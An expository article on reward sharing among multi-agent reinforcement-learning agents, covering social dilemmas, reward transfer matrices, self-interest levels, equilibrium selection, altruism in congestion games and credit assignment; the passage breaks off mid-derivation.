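# Reward sharing among learning agents: what it achieves in training and where it is unavailable

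## What reward sharing is and in what sense it is centralized

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that behaviour that led to more reward becomes more frequent. When several agents learn at the same time in one environment, each normally has its own reward, and an action that raises one agent's reward may lower another's. Reward sharing is any rule that makes an agent's training reward depend partly on the other agents' rewards. Researchers use it mainly to get agents to cooperate when they would otherwise learn behaviour that leaves them all worse off.

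Reward sharing is centralized in the sense that someone has to collect the agents' rewards, combine them, and send the result back to every learner, even if each agent keeps its own neural network and its own observations. This is easy in a simulator, where one designer controls everything. When agents from two companies meet in a market, no one has that control over both.

### Several learners in one environment

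An agent's policy is the rule by which it acts: given an observation $o_i$, the policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ sets the probability of each action $a_i$. The standard model for several agents acting over many steps is the Markov game. At each step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, all $n$ agents act at once, and the state and the joint action $\vec{a}_t$ together fix the odds of the next state and the reward $r_i$ that each agent $i$ receives. Each agent learns to maximise its expected return, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

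$$R_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(\vec{a}_t, s_t)\right]$$

Agent $i$'s reward depends on every agent's actions, so no agent alone controls its return. In most of the games relevant here, the agents also see only part of the state, typically a small window around themselves.

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, sort multi-agent games by how the agents' rewards relate. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero. Mixed-motive games fall between the two, with individual rewards that partly agree and partly conflict. Reward sharing matters most in these mixed-motive games.

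The simplest way to train the agents is independent learning, in which each agent learns from its own observations and reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Any single-agent algorithm can be used. But the other agents are also learning, so this environment keeps changing, and an action that earned a high reward early in training may earn a low one later. Du and colleagues note that independent learners often fail to converge for this reason.

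They can also converge perfectly well on something bad. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest example. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, build it from two rules: an agent that defects gains 1 for itself, and an agent that cooperates gives 3 to the other. That yields these payoffs, with the row agent's reward first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
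|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other agent does, switching from cooperation to defection adds 1 to an agent's own reward and takes 3 from the other. Two agents that each follow their own reward therefore end at 1 each when they could have had 3. The sum of the agents' rewards, their social welfare, falls from 6 to 4 with one defection and to 2 with both. A social dilemma is any situation with this general shape: each agent may gain by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. (Social welfare counts only the agents in the game. Anyone outside whom their cooperation harms does not enter the sum.)

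### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

In most situations of interest, cooperation is a skill that an agent has to learn, and its benefits arrive late, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is a single move. Two simulated worlds are now the usual test beds for this kind of learned cooperation. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes both for groups of five agents moving about a two-dimensional grid. Later versions have seven agents.

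In Clean Up, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. Pollution steadily fills a river some distance away, slowing the apples' growth and stopping it once 40% of the river is covered. In the 2018 version, each episode starts just past that point, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward itself, and the cleaner has to leave the orchard to do it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of more than 50 multi-agent environments, describes a seven-player version in which apples grow fastest when two players clean at once. Two cleaners could therefore supply apples for all seven agents, but each agent would earn more by staying in the orchard while others clean.

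In Commons Harvest, apples are there from the start and agents must avoid picking them too fast, whereas in Clean Up they must work for the common good. An apple regrows only if other apples remain near it. In the 2018 version, the chance of regrowth is 0.05 when at least three apples remain within two squares, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none, so a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. The seven-player version in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) has four large patches and two small ones. An agent that picks the last apple in a patch keeps the whole apple, but all seven agents lose the patch.

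Agents in both worlds can also penalize each other. In the 2018 games, an agent can fine another, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's. In the *Melting Pot* version of Clean Up, a hit removes the target from play for 50 steps.

Nobody can write out payoff tables for worlds this complicated, so Hughes and colleagues tested by experiment whether they are social dilemmas. In Harvest, they forced some agents to cooperate by stopping them from picking apples in sparse areas. In Clean Up, they forced some agents to free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cooperation. They then trained the groups and compared what cooperators and defectors earned as the number of cooperators varied. Both games met the definition of a social dilemma. Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, instead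 call Harvest a "pure-motive" environment because every agent has an interest in keeping the apples growing. That is true of the group over a whole episode, but it leaves out the short-run temptation that the 2018 payoffs show, so Harvest belongs with the dilemmas.

### A team reward, a transfer, a preference

Researchers use "reward sharing" for at least three arrangements, and the differences matter once the agents belong to different people. Suppose one agent defects and the other cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the environment gives the defector a reward of 4 and the cooperator a reward of 0.

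With a *team reward*, every agent learns from the same number, the sum or average of the group's rewards. If it is the average, both agents receive 2, no matter which of them collected the 4.

In a *transfer*, each agent gives part of its reward to others, so the total stays the same. If both agents give away a quarter, the defector ends with 3 and the cooperator with 1, which still adds up to 4. Willis and colleagues give the example of villagers who log a common forest and sign a contract to divide a portion of their wood among their neighbours. Each villager then gains less from felling one more tree, and has a stake in the trees that the others will fell later if the forest survives. Their general version uses a reward transfer matrix, a table of the fractions of each agent's reward that go to every agent, including itself. Each agent's fractions must add up to one, which keeps the total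 reward unchanged. Reward exchange is the symmetric special case, in which every agent keeps the same fraction of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others.

With a *preference*, an agent reads the others' rewards and its own training reward changes accordingly, but nothing changes hands. Inequity aversion, the form that Hughes and colleagues studied, comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. Agent $i$, whose own reward is $r_i$, learns from

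$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

Here $B_i$ is the average amount by which the other agents' rewards exceed agent $i$'s, counting zero for each agent that earns less. $A_i$ is the average amount by which agent $i$'s reward exceeds the others', counting zero for each agent that earns more. The weight $\alpha_i$ penalises the agent for being behind and $\beta_i$ penalises it for being ahead, roughly envy and guilt. If both weights are one half, the defector's 4 becomes 2 and the cooperator's 0 becomes −2, although the environment still gives them 4 and 0. In a Markov game the agents earn rewards at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared sums of recent rewards, with older rewards counting less, instead of single rewards. They let every agent observe everyone's sum at every step. Social value orientation, which sets how much an agent weighs others' rewards against its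 own, is another preference of this kind.

These arrangements make no difference to a learning algorithm, which just adjusts the policy using the reward it receives. Some even produce the same rewards. For example, a transfer in which each of $n$ agents keeps exactly $1/n$ of its reward gives everyone the team average. Inside one designer's simulator, a reward is only a number, and the designer can add to it freely. But if the reward stands for money or timber, a transfer leaves somebody with less of it, and a preference leaves its holder acting against its own interest with nothing in return. Willis and colleagues object that preferences often leave the source of the extra reward unexplained, and that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt them. Transfers avoid that objection but require a currency that all agents value equally and an agreement that binds them.

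### Who reads the rewards, and who sets the objectives

Willis and colleagues gave each agent its own network, with no shared parameters and a policy that received only that agent's observations. They place their work among methods for independent agents that operate without centralized control. But Xiang and colleagues classify reward sharing as a centralized approach, alongside methods in which all agents share one network.

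Reward sharing centralizes the calculation of rewards, even when each agent has its own network. In Clean Up with seven agents and a team reward, each agent's reward includes apples that others ate outside its field of view, so it cannot calculate that reward itself. Some process outside the agent must read all seven rewards, at every step or at the end of the episode, and combine them. Xiang and colleagues criticize social value orientation on these grounds, because it requires each agent to know its peers' rewards at every step. They add that letting agents distribute their own rewards partly avoids the problem but requires explicit communication between them. A designer may also lack access to the collective reward, and Hughes and colleagues mention privacy as one reason.

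Besides reading the rewards, someone must also set every agent's objective or hold the agents to their promises. If one agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma learns from the team average and the other only from its own reward, the first learns to cooperate and the second learns to defect, and they receive 0 and 4 respectively. A promised transfer has a similar weakness, because once the others have done their part, the agent that owes them a share does better by keeping it. In a simulator, the designer solves this problem by writing every agent's reward function. Among separate parties, a contract could do the same, and the centre is then whatever enforces the contract.

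Reward sharing is centralized in that it combines the agents' individual rewards into a common one. A common reward does not by itself make training centralized in the textbook sense. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines cooperative learning as the case in which all agents share a single joint reward, yet he counts agents that each learn alone from that reward as decentralized. In his setting, however, the environment provides the joint reward as part of the problem, whereas reward sharing constructs it from individual rewards. Amato also reads centralized training broadly, as using any information or coordination during learning that is unavailable when the agents later act, and this can include constructing a common reward. Sharma, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Survey of Recent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms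 Utilizing Centralized Training*, list reward sharing as a mechanism of centralized training, along with the sharing of gradients, actions, parameters and observations.

### Pooling information without pooling rewards

Most of what the literature calls centralized training pools information and can leave the rewards unchanged. It usually does this through the critic. Many algorithms train two networks per agent: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return that will follow from the current situation. The learning algorithm uses this estimate to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. A centralized critic receives more information than the actor. In the notation of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the actor chooses $a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$ from its local observation, while the critic may estimate $Q_i(s, a_1,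 \dots, a_N)$ from the full state and all agents' actions. This helps with the shifting environment of independent learning, because the critic's inputs include the other agents' actions, so changes in their policies need not be treated as noise.

None of this changes what the agent is rewarded for. MADDPG, a 2017 algorithm, gives each agent a critic that takes all agents' actions as input but predicts only that agent's reward, and it works for rivals as well as partners. In Clean Up, a selfish agent with such a critic would better estimate how much reward it gets from staying in the orchard, but it would have no new reason to clean. Agents can also share parameters, running copies of one network and learning faster from their combined experience, while each still receives only its own reward.

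| Training arrangement | What the agents pool in training | What each agent maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | Nothing | Its own reward |
| Separate networks with reward exchange | Rewards | A mix of its own and others' rewards |
| MADDPG with individual rewards | Observations and actions | Its own reward |
| One shared critic with a team reward | Observations, actions and rewards | The team's reward |

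The two kinds of pooling often occur together. A single critic for the whole group produces a single estimate, which is enough if all agents have the same reward. Du and colleagues point out that each agent needs its own critic when rewards are local and private. Much of the best-known work assumes a team reward, so a reader can easily credit the critic with cooperation that the team reward produced.

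### Acting alone after central training

The dominant approach in the field is called centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the algorithm may use anything available, including the full state, the other agents' policies and a joint estimate of value. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to the 1950s theory of team decisions, in which a planner worked out a solution for the whole team and then gave each member its part. He also observes that nobody has formally defined the approach.

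The recipe works because the critic is needed only to improve the actor during training, and designers discard it before deploying the agents. A trained policy also runs without a reward, shared or not, because it only takes in observations and puts out actions. An agent that learned to clean the river under a team reward will still walk to the river when nobody is adding up apples any more, and an observer who saw only its behaviour could not tell that its training had combined seven agents' rewards. "Decentralized" therefore describes how the agent acts and doesn't specify how it was trained.

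The recipe requires a centralized training phase. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey of learning for traffic and vehicles, warns that the central infrastructure may be infeasible where systems are fully distributed or privacy is critical. Du and colleagues say that a central controller is rarely available in practical applications unless the designer has a simulator, as in video games and robotics. An agent that keeps learning after release still needs rewards to learn from, but it has only its own unless someone continues to collect the other agents' rewards and pass them on.

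## How sharing changes the agents' incentives

Reward exchange can be written as a formula. If each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ and the environment gives agent $i$ the reward $r_i$, that agent learns from

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

This makes defecting less attractive in two ways: the agent keeps only part of what it gains, and it bears part of what the others lose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting gains an agent 1 and costs the other 3, so with exchange it changes the reward that the agent learns from by

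$$s \cdot 1 - (1-s)\cdot 3 = 4s - 3$$

The table gives one agent's reward after exchange for three values of $s$.

| Share kept | Both cooperate | It cooperates, the other defects | It defects, the other cooperates | Both defect | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | +1 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1 | −0.6 |

With $s = 1$, the agents share no reward, and an agent gains 1 by defecting. At $s = 3/4$, defecting neither raises nor lowers its reward. At $s = 0.6$, defecting lowers its reward by 0.6 whatever the other agent does, so cooperation is dominant, meaning that it is always the agent's best action. Two agents that each maximize only the reward they receive then get 3 each instead of 1.

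The rewards for mutual cooperation and mutual defection are the same in every row, because swapping equal fractions of equal rewards leaves each agent's reward unchanged. Sharing changes an agent's reward only when the two agents act differently.

### The self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation stays dominant the symmetrical self-interest level, $s^*$. Writing $\vec{a}_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, they define it as

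$$s^* = \max\{\, s \mid R_i'(C, \vec{a}_{-i}, s) > R_i'(D, \vec{a}_{-i}, s) \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } \vec{a}_{-i} \,\}$$

$s^*$ is the edge of the range, so agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma are indifferent at exactly 3/4 and cooperate at any smaller share. The lower $s^*$ is, the stronger the pull towards defection and the larger the stake agents need in each other's success.

The level cannot fall below $1/n$. At the other end, $s = 1$ means that agents share nothing. At $s = 1/n$, every agent receives the team average, so an agent can raise its own reward only by raising the total. Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma so that cooperating raises the total whatever the others do, so cooperation must be dominant at this share. The lower bound depends on that definition. If a lone cooperator can reduce the total, as in one of the games below, even a team reward may not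 make cooperation dominant.

Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by the same positive number, leaves $s^*$ unchanged. Repeating the game a known number of times also leaves it unchanged. In the last round, the agents have no later rounds to consider, so they play it as a single game. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn.

Agents that share too little of their reward to cooperate fully may still cooperate partly. Willis and colleagues show this with a public fund in their 2025 paper. Suppose five agents each have a dollar. The fund multiplies the first 50 cents of each agent's contribution by 4 and anything beyond that by 2, then splits the proceeds equally among all five. A cent multiplied by $k$ returns $k/5$ of a cent to every agent, and exchanging rewards does not change this because everyone receives the same amount. But a contributor that keeps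 a share $s$ of its own reward bears only that share of the cent it gave up, so contributing pays when $s < k/5$. Each agent therefore contributes 50 cents when $s$ is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the full dollar when $s$ is below 0.4. Clean Up and Commons Harvest are too complicated for such a calculation, so the same paper estimates their $s^*$ by training agents at smaller and smaller values of $s$.

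### Larger groups

To see what happens with more agents, Willis and colleagues extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to $n$ players. An agent that defects gains $d$. An agent that cooperates gives the others $c$ in total, so each of them receives $c/(n-1)$. After exchange, defecting changes an agent's reward by

$$s\,d - \frac{1-s}{n-1}\,c$$

Setting this to zero gives

$$s^* = \frac{c}{c + d(n-1)}$$

With $c = 3$ and $d = 1$, as in the two-player game, the shares are:

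| Agents | Share an agent can keep | Share each other agent receives | Share kept under a team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/10 |

In every row, the share an agent keeps of its own reward is three times the share it receives of any one co-player's. This matches the game, where cooperating adds 3 to the others' rewards and takes 1 from the cooperator's. The share kept falls as the number of agents grows, because each additional co-player must receive a third as much as the agent keeps. With ten agents, each can still keep two and a half times the share of its own reward that a team reward would leave it.

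The threshold falls in this game because a fixed benefit is split among more agents as the group grows, so it need not fall in other games. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) analyses a version in which a cooperator benefits each of the other agents by a fixed amount, so the total benefit grows with the group. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises every other agent's by 3. After exchange, an agent that defects gains $s$ and loses $3(1-s)$, so the threshold is 3/4 for any number of agents.

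Apt and Schäfer use a different yardstick, the selfishness level. They add a fraction $\alpha$ of the group's total reward to every agent's own reward, then look for the smallest $\alpha$ at which some outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium. (In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its action while the others keep theirs.) When the same incentive sets both thresholds, as it does in these games, one converts into the other by

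$$\alpha = \frac{1-s}{ns-1}$$

The two measures can change differently as the group grows. In the game with a fixed benefit, the selfishness level stays at 1/2 while $s^*$ falls. In the game with a growing benefit, $s^*$ stays at 3/4 while the selfishness level drops from 1/2 with two agents to 1/5 with three and 1/26 with ten. Apt and Schäfer conclude that their dilemma becomes less acute as the group grows. The weight an agent must put on the total does fall, but the fraction of its reward that it must give away stays the same.

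Their measure, the selfishness level, can also be infinite. In Matching Pennies the two rewards always sum to zero, so adding a fraction of the total changes nothing. Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce, and their model of the tragedy of the commons have infinite selfishness levels for a different reason. Near the quantity that is best for the group, an agent gains by taking slightly more, while the total barely changes. Any extra weight on its own reward therefore gives it an incentive to take more, and in terms of reward exchange, only the full team reward removes that incentive.

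### Giving more to some agents than to others

When an agent's behaviour affects only some of the others, equal exchange makes it give away more of its reward than is needed to encourage cooperation. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the symmetric game, a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the other two players. In the cyclical game, it gives 3 to a single neighbour (agent 1 to agent 2, agent 2 to agent 3, and agent 3 to agent 1). Under equal exchange, agents can keep at most 3/5 of their own rewards in both games. If they can choose whom to share with, they can keep 3/4 in the cyclical game but still only 3/5 in the symmetric one.

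The transfer matrix that achieves this in the cyclical game is

$$\mathbf{T} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry $t_{ij}$ of the matrix $\mathbf{T}$ is the fraction of agent $i$'s reward that goes to agent $j$, so each row sums to one, and agent $j$ ends up with $r_j' = \sum_i t_{ij}\, r_i$. In matrix form this is $\vec{r}\,' = \mathbf{T}^{\top}\vec{r}$. The paper omits the transpose and writes $\vec{r}\,' = \mathbf{T}\vec{r}$, which would make $t_{ij}$ the fraction of agent $j$'s reward that goes to agent $i$. That conflicts with the paper's definition of the entries and with the constraints it uses to compute them.

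Each column lists the shares one agent receives, so agent 1 gets 3/4 of its own reward and 1/4 of agent 2's. If agent 1 defects, its own reward rises by 1 and agent 2's falls by 3. Agent 1 therefore gains 3/4 and loses 3/4, breaking even as intended. If the rows were read this way instead, agent 1 would get 1/4 of agent 3's reward, which its actions don't affect, so it would still gain by defecting.

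A linear program finds such matrices. This is a standard kind of optimisation problem, in which both the goal and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the entries $t_{ij}$ and a number $z$, and the program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } \quad & z \\
\text{subject to } \quad & t_{ii} \ge z \\
& 0 \le t_{ij} \le 1, \qquad \sum_j t_{ij} = 1 \\
& \sum_j t_{ji}\,\big[R_j(D, \vec{a}_{-i}) - R_j(C, \vec{a}_{-i})\big] \le 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and all } \vec{a}_{-i}
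\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint makes $z$ the smallest share that any agent keeps. The next two require each agent to allocate all of its reward and no more. The last requires that, whatever the others do, no agent can increase its reward after transfers by defecting. Willis and colleagues call the resulting $z$ the general self-interest level, $g^*$. It is never lower than $s^*$, because equal exchange is one of the matrices the program can choose. The program maximises the smallest share kept, and does not minimise the total reward transferred.

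How much the extra freedom helps depends on who affects whom. In a ring of ten agents that each benefit only the next one, $g^*$ is still 3/4, while under equal exchange they would keep only 1/4. If agents affect everyone but their influence halves with each step around the ring, $g^*$ falls towards 3/7 as the ring grows, and sharing rewards with the two nearest neighbours is enough. The freedom doesn't help when one central agent plays against all the others, because it has to share rewards with all of them. For a three-player game whose payoffs follow no pattern, the paper reports a $g^*$ of 0.487 and an $s^*$ of 0.364.

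The program needs the full payoff table, which has $2^n$ combinations of actions. On a laptop, the paper's solver took 0.02 seconds for one game with eight players and 86 seconds with seventeen. The time roughly tripled with each added player. The table for a thirty-player game would contain about 30 billion numbers.

The smallest transfers can also look unfair. Suppose agent 1's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma are three times as large, so that mutual cooperation gives 9 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2. Willis and colleagues also subtract a tiny amount from agent 1's reward for defecting alone, so that cooperation still raises the total. Each agent can keep half of its reward. Agent 2 gives its other half to agent 1, but agent 1 needs to give only 1/18 of its reward to make agent 2 cooperate. That leaves 4/9 of agent 1's reward. If agent 1 kept this surplus, it would again gain by defecting.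 If agent 2 gets it, both end at 6, and agent 1 has lost a third of what it earned. Willis and colleagues suggest giving the surplus to a "lawyer", an extra party that follows a rule fixed in advance and distributes the surplus only to agents that cooperated. With one such rule, the agents end at 8 and 4. This doesn't establish whether separate owners would sign any of these contracts.

### Which equilibrium learning reaches

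Sharing can help even when it does not make cooperation dominant. In a Stag Hunt, two agents each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and foraging, which is safe. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, study how such agents learn. One set of payoffs in the range they cover is:

| | Other hunts | Other forages |
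|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both agents hunt and one where both forage. Both agents do better hunting together, so their interests do not conflict, but hunting is risky. An agent that believes its partner will hunt with probability $p$ expects $2p - 2(1-p)$ from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it should hunt only if $p$ is at least 0.75.

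Peysakhovich and Lerer then change what an agent values, giving weight $w$ to its partner's reward and $1-w$ to its own. For two agents, these are the rewards that exchange produces with $s = 1-w$. At $w = 0.5$, each outcome is worth the average of the two rewards. Hunting alone is worth −0.5 instead of −2, because the partner still gets its 1 from foraging. Leaving the partner to hunt alone is also worth −0.5, where before it was worth 1. The agent hunts if

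$$2p - 0.5(1-p) \ge -0.5p + 1(1-p)$$

which holds when $p \ge 0.375$. The required belief has halved.

In general, let $h$ be the payoff when both hunt, $g$ for hunting alone, $c$ for foraging while the other hunts and $m$ when both forage, with $h > c \ge m > g$. The required belief is

$$p^* = \frac{(m-g) - w(c-g)}{h + m - g - c}$$

and it falls steadily as $w$ rises. The theorem concerns agents that start with some belief about each other, choose their best action given that belief, and adjust it towards what they see. If both start above their thresholds, both hunt, each sees the other hunting, and they keep hunting. If both start below, they settle on foraging. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the learning rule. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium are its basin of attraction. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the basin of joint hunting grows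 as either agent puts more weight on the other's reward. They also prove that a large enough weight in just one agent leaves joint hunting as the only place where learning can settle.

Suppose the two starting beliefs are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Selfish agents then both start above 0.75 about 6% of the time, while agents that weigh both rewards equally both start above 0.375 about 39% of the time. A reinforcement learner has no explicit belief of this kind, but the rewards it receives early in training depend in the same way on how often its partner hunts.

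Joint foraging remains an equilibrium under a team reward in this game because an agent that switches to hunting alone lowers the total from 2 to −1, which hurts both agents. This is the exception to the $1/n$ bound. In Willis and colleagues' version of the Stag Hunt, each agent gets 4 for hunting together, 0 for hunting alone, 3 for foraging while the other hunts and 1 for foraging together. A lone hunter there raises the total from 2 to 3. The required belief reaches zero at $w = 1/3$, which agrees with their reported $s^*$ of 2/3.

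Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained agents by policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly towards higher reward. In the two-player game, changing one agent's reward worked almost as well as changing both. If only one agent cares about its partner in a Stag Hunt, it can raise its own long-run payoff by drawing the partner towards the better equilibrium, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it ends up exploited.

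Their results with five agents were less encouraging. When one central agent played against four others who met only it, rewarding the central agent for the others' payoffs as well as its own greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted. When everyone played against everyone, a single agent rewarded this way had little influence. In the "weak-link" game, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus an amount that rises with its own effort. The agents coordinated poorly in this game even when all five were rewarded for the group's payoffs and the multiple was high. This may be because a team reward, like an individual one, discourages an agent from raising its effort alone when everyone is at the same level. If everyone is at effort 2 and one agent moves to 3, its own payoff falls and the lowest effort stays at 2, so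 the group's total falls, although all five would gain by moving together.

### When one agent should defect

Sometimes a group does best when its agents do different things. Willis and colleagues built a three-player game, Too Many Cooks in Prison, to show how this affects reward sharing. They took the symmetric three-player Prisoner's Dilemma and subtracted 1 from everyone's reward whenever all three choose the same action. They compare the game to paying tax, where public projects are worth more than private spending, but a government with too much money starts to waste it.

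| Number of defectors | Total reward | Each cooperator, before exchange | Each defector, before exchange | Each cooperator, $s = 3/5$ | Each defector, $s = 3/5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| 1 | 7 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

The total is highest with exactly one defector. If the agents keep 3/5 or slightly less, each of the three outcomes with one defector is a Nash equilibrium. The defector's reward would drop from 3 to 2 if it cooperated, and a cooperator gains nothing by becoming the second defector. This satisfies Apt and Schäfer's criterion, because an outcome with the highest total is now an equilibrium.

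But the agents still have to determine which one defects. Reward exchange treats all three alike, so it cannot make defection dominant for one agent and cooperation dominant for the other two. If all three follow the same rule and choose independently, they do best when each defects with probability 1/6, which gives an average total of 6.25 instead of 7. Agents with separate networks may take on different roles by chance during training, and a signal they all observe would also solve the problem. Clean Up poses a similar problem, since two cleaners can supply all seven agents and an equal split of rewards doesn't determine which two clean.

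An unequal transfer matrix can assign the roles, if the agents agree beforehand who takes which. For agent 1 as the defector, the paper gives

$$\mathbf{T} = \frac{1}{11}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 & 4 \\ 0 & 3 & 8 \\ 0 & 8 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Agent 1 keeps 3/11 of its reward and gives 4/11 to each of the others, who give it nothing and exchange most of their rewards with each other. Defecting is now dominant for agent 1 and cooperating is dominant for agents 2 and 3, even though all three keep far less than 3/5 of their own rewards. Agent 1 collects 4 from the environment but ends with about 1.1 after sharing, while the two cooperators end with about 3 each.

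### Sharing that makes bad outcomes stable

Sharing can also create a bad equilibrium that selfish agents would escape. Suppose two agents use an old data format and could both move to a better one. An agent that switches alone gains 1, but the other loses 3 because it can no longer read the first agent's files. Switching alone therefore lowers their combined reward by 2, so agents that share rewards have no incentive to do it.

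| | Other switches | Other stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Switch** | 3, 3 | 2, −2 |
| **Stay** | −2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Switching is better for a selfish agent whatever the other does, so two selfish agents end at 3 each. With reward exchange, switching first changes an agent's reward by $s - 3(1-s) = 4s - 3$, the same expression as for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When agents keep less than 3/4 of their own rewards, this change is negative, because the agent that switches first shares the other's loss. Sharing this much discourages defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it can leave both agents stuck at 1.

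Theorists have studied this effect most closely in congestion games, where agents choose among roads, machines or other resources that become slower as more agents use them. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, let each agent minimise its own cost plus a fraction $\theta$ of everyone else's. At $\theta = 0$ it is selfish, and at $\theta = 1$ all agents minimise the group's total cost, as they would with a team reward. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For congestion games in which delays grow linearly with the number of users, a tight bound from 2010, which Chen and colleagues restate, is

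$$\frac{5 + 4\theta}{2 + \theta}$$

The worst equilibrium can cost 2.5 times the lowest possible when agents are selfish, and 3 times when they are fully altruistic. Chen and colleagues bound the cost of the best equilibrium at $2/(1+\theta)$ times the lowest possible, which falls from 2 to 1 as the level of altruism $\theta$ rises from 0 to 1. They explain both results by the fact that one agent's change of route can affect many others, so an altruistic agent will reject some changes that a selfish agent would make. More arrangements are therefore stable, some better and some worse than those that are stable among selfish agents.

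The effect of sharing depends on the kind of game. If each agent chooses one resource from the same list, such as one of several parallel roads, the bound on the worst equilibrium improves from 4/3 to 1 as altruism increases. If agents split the cost of shared facilities, the bound for $n$ agents is $n/(1-\theta)$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 1. There is therefore no general guarantee that more sharing leads to better equilibria, although these bounds describe the worst game in each class and do not predict what sharing will do in a typical one.

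Another risk arises when only some agents care about the group. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) models traffic with so many drivers that no single one affects congestion. Some are fully altruistic, like benevolent self-driving cars, and the rest are selfish. On series-parallel networks, where roads are joined end to end or side by side, the altruists can make congestion worse than if everyone were selfish. The worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic and disappears as that share approaches zero or one. It also grows with how steeply delays rise as roads fill. Hill and Brown (2024) therefore looked for conditions that guarantee altruists help on such networks, in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*. A designer who controls every car can avoid this harm by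 making them all altruistic, but a company that controls only half of them cannot assume that doing the same with its own cars will reduce congestion.

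## Telling who earned a shared reward

The calculations so far assume that an agent knows how each of its actions changes its reward. A learning agent has to find this out by trial and error, and sharing makes that harder because its reward now also depends on everyone else's actions. In Clean Up with a team reward, an agent's reward rises whenever anyone eats an apple, whether the agent was cleaning, picking or standing still. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's action, at which moment, caused a reward. Agents with an incentive to cooperate may still not learn how, because they cannot tell which of their actions helped.

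### How the noise grows with the group

Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, used a test problem simple enough to work through by hand. Each of $n$ agents repeatedly chooses between two actions. The right action earns it 1 with probability 0.8, the wrong one earns it 1 with probability 0.2, and otherwise it earns nothing. No agent's choice affects another's reward, so there is no dilemma, and the only question is how long it takes to find the right action.

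Suppose one agent tries each action in half of its trials while the others choose at random. The right action earns it 0.6 more per trial on average. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance, for a given action, of the reward it learns from. After $m$ trials, the difference between its two averages has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. If the agent needs a difference of three standard errors before it can trust what it sees, it needs

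$$m = \frac{9 \cdot 4\sigma^2}{0.6^2} = 100\,\sigma^2$$

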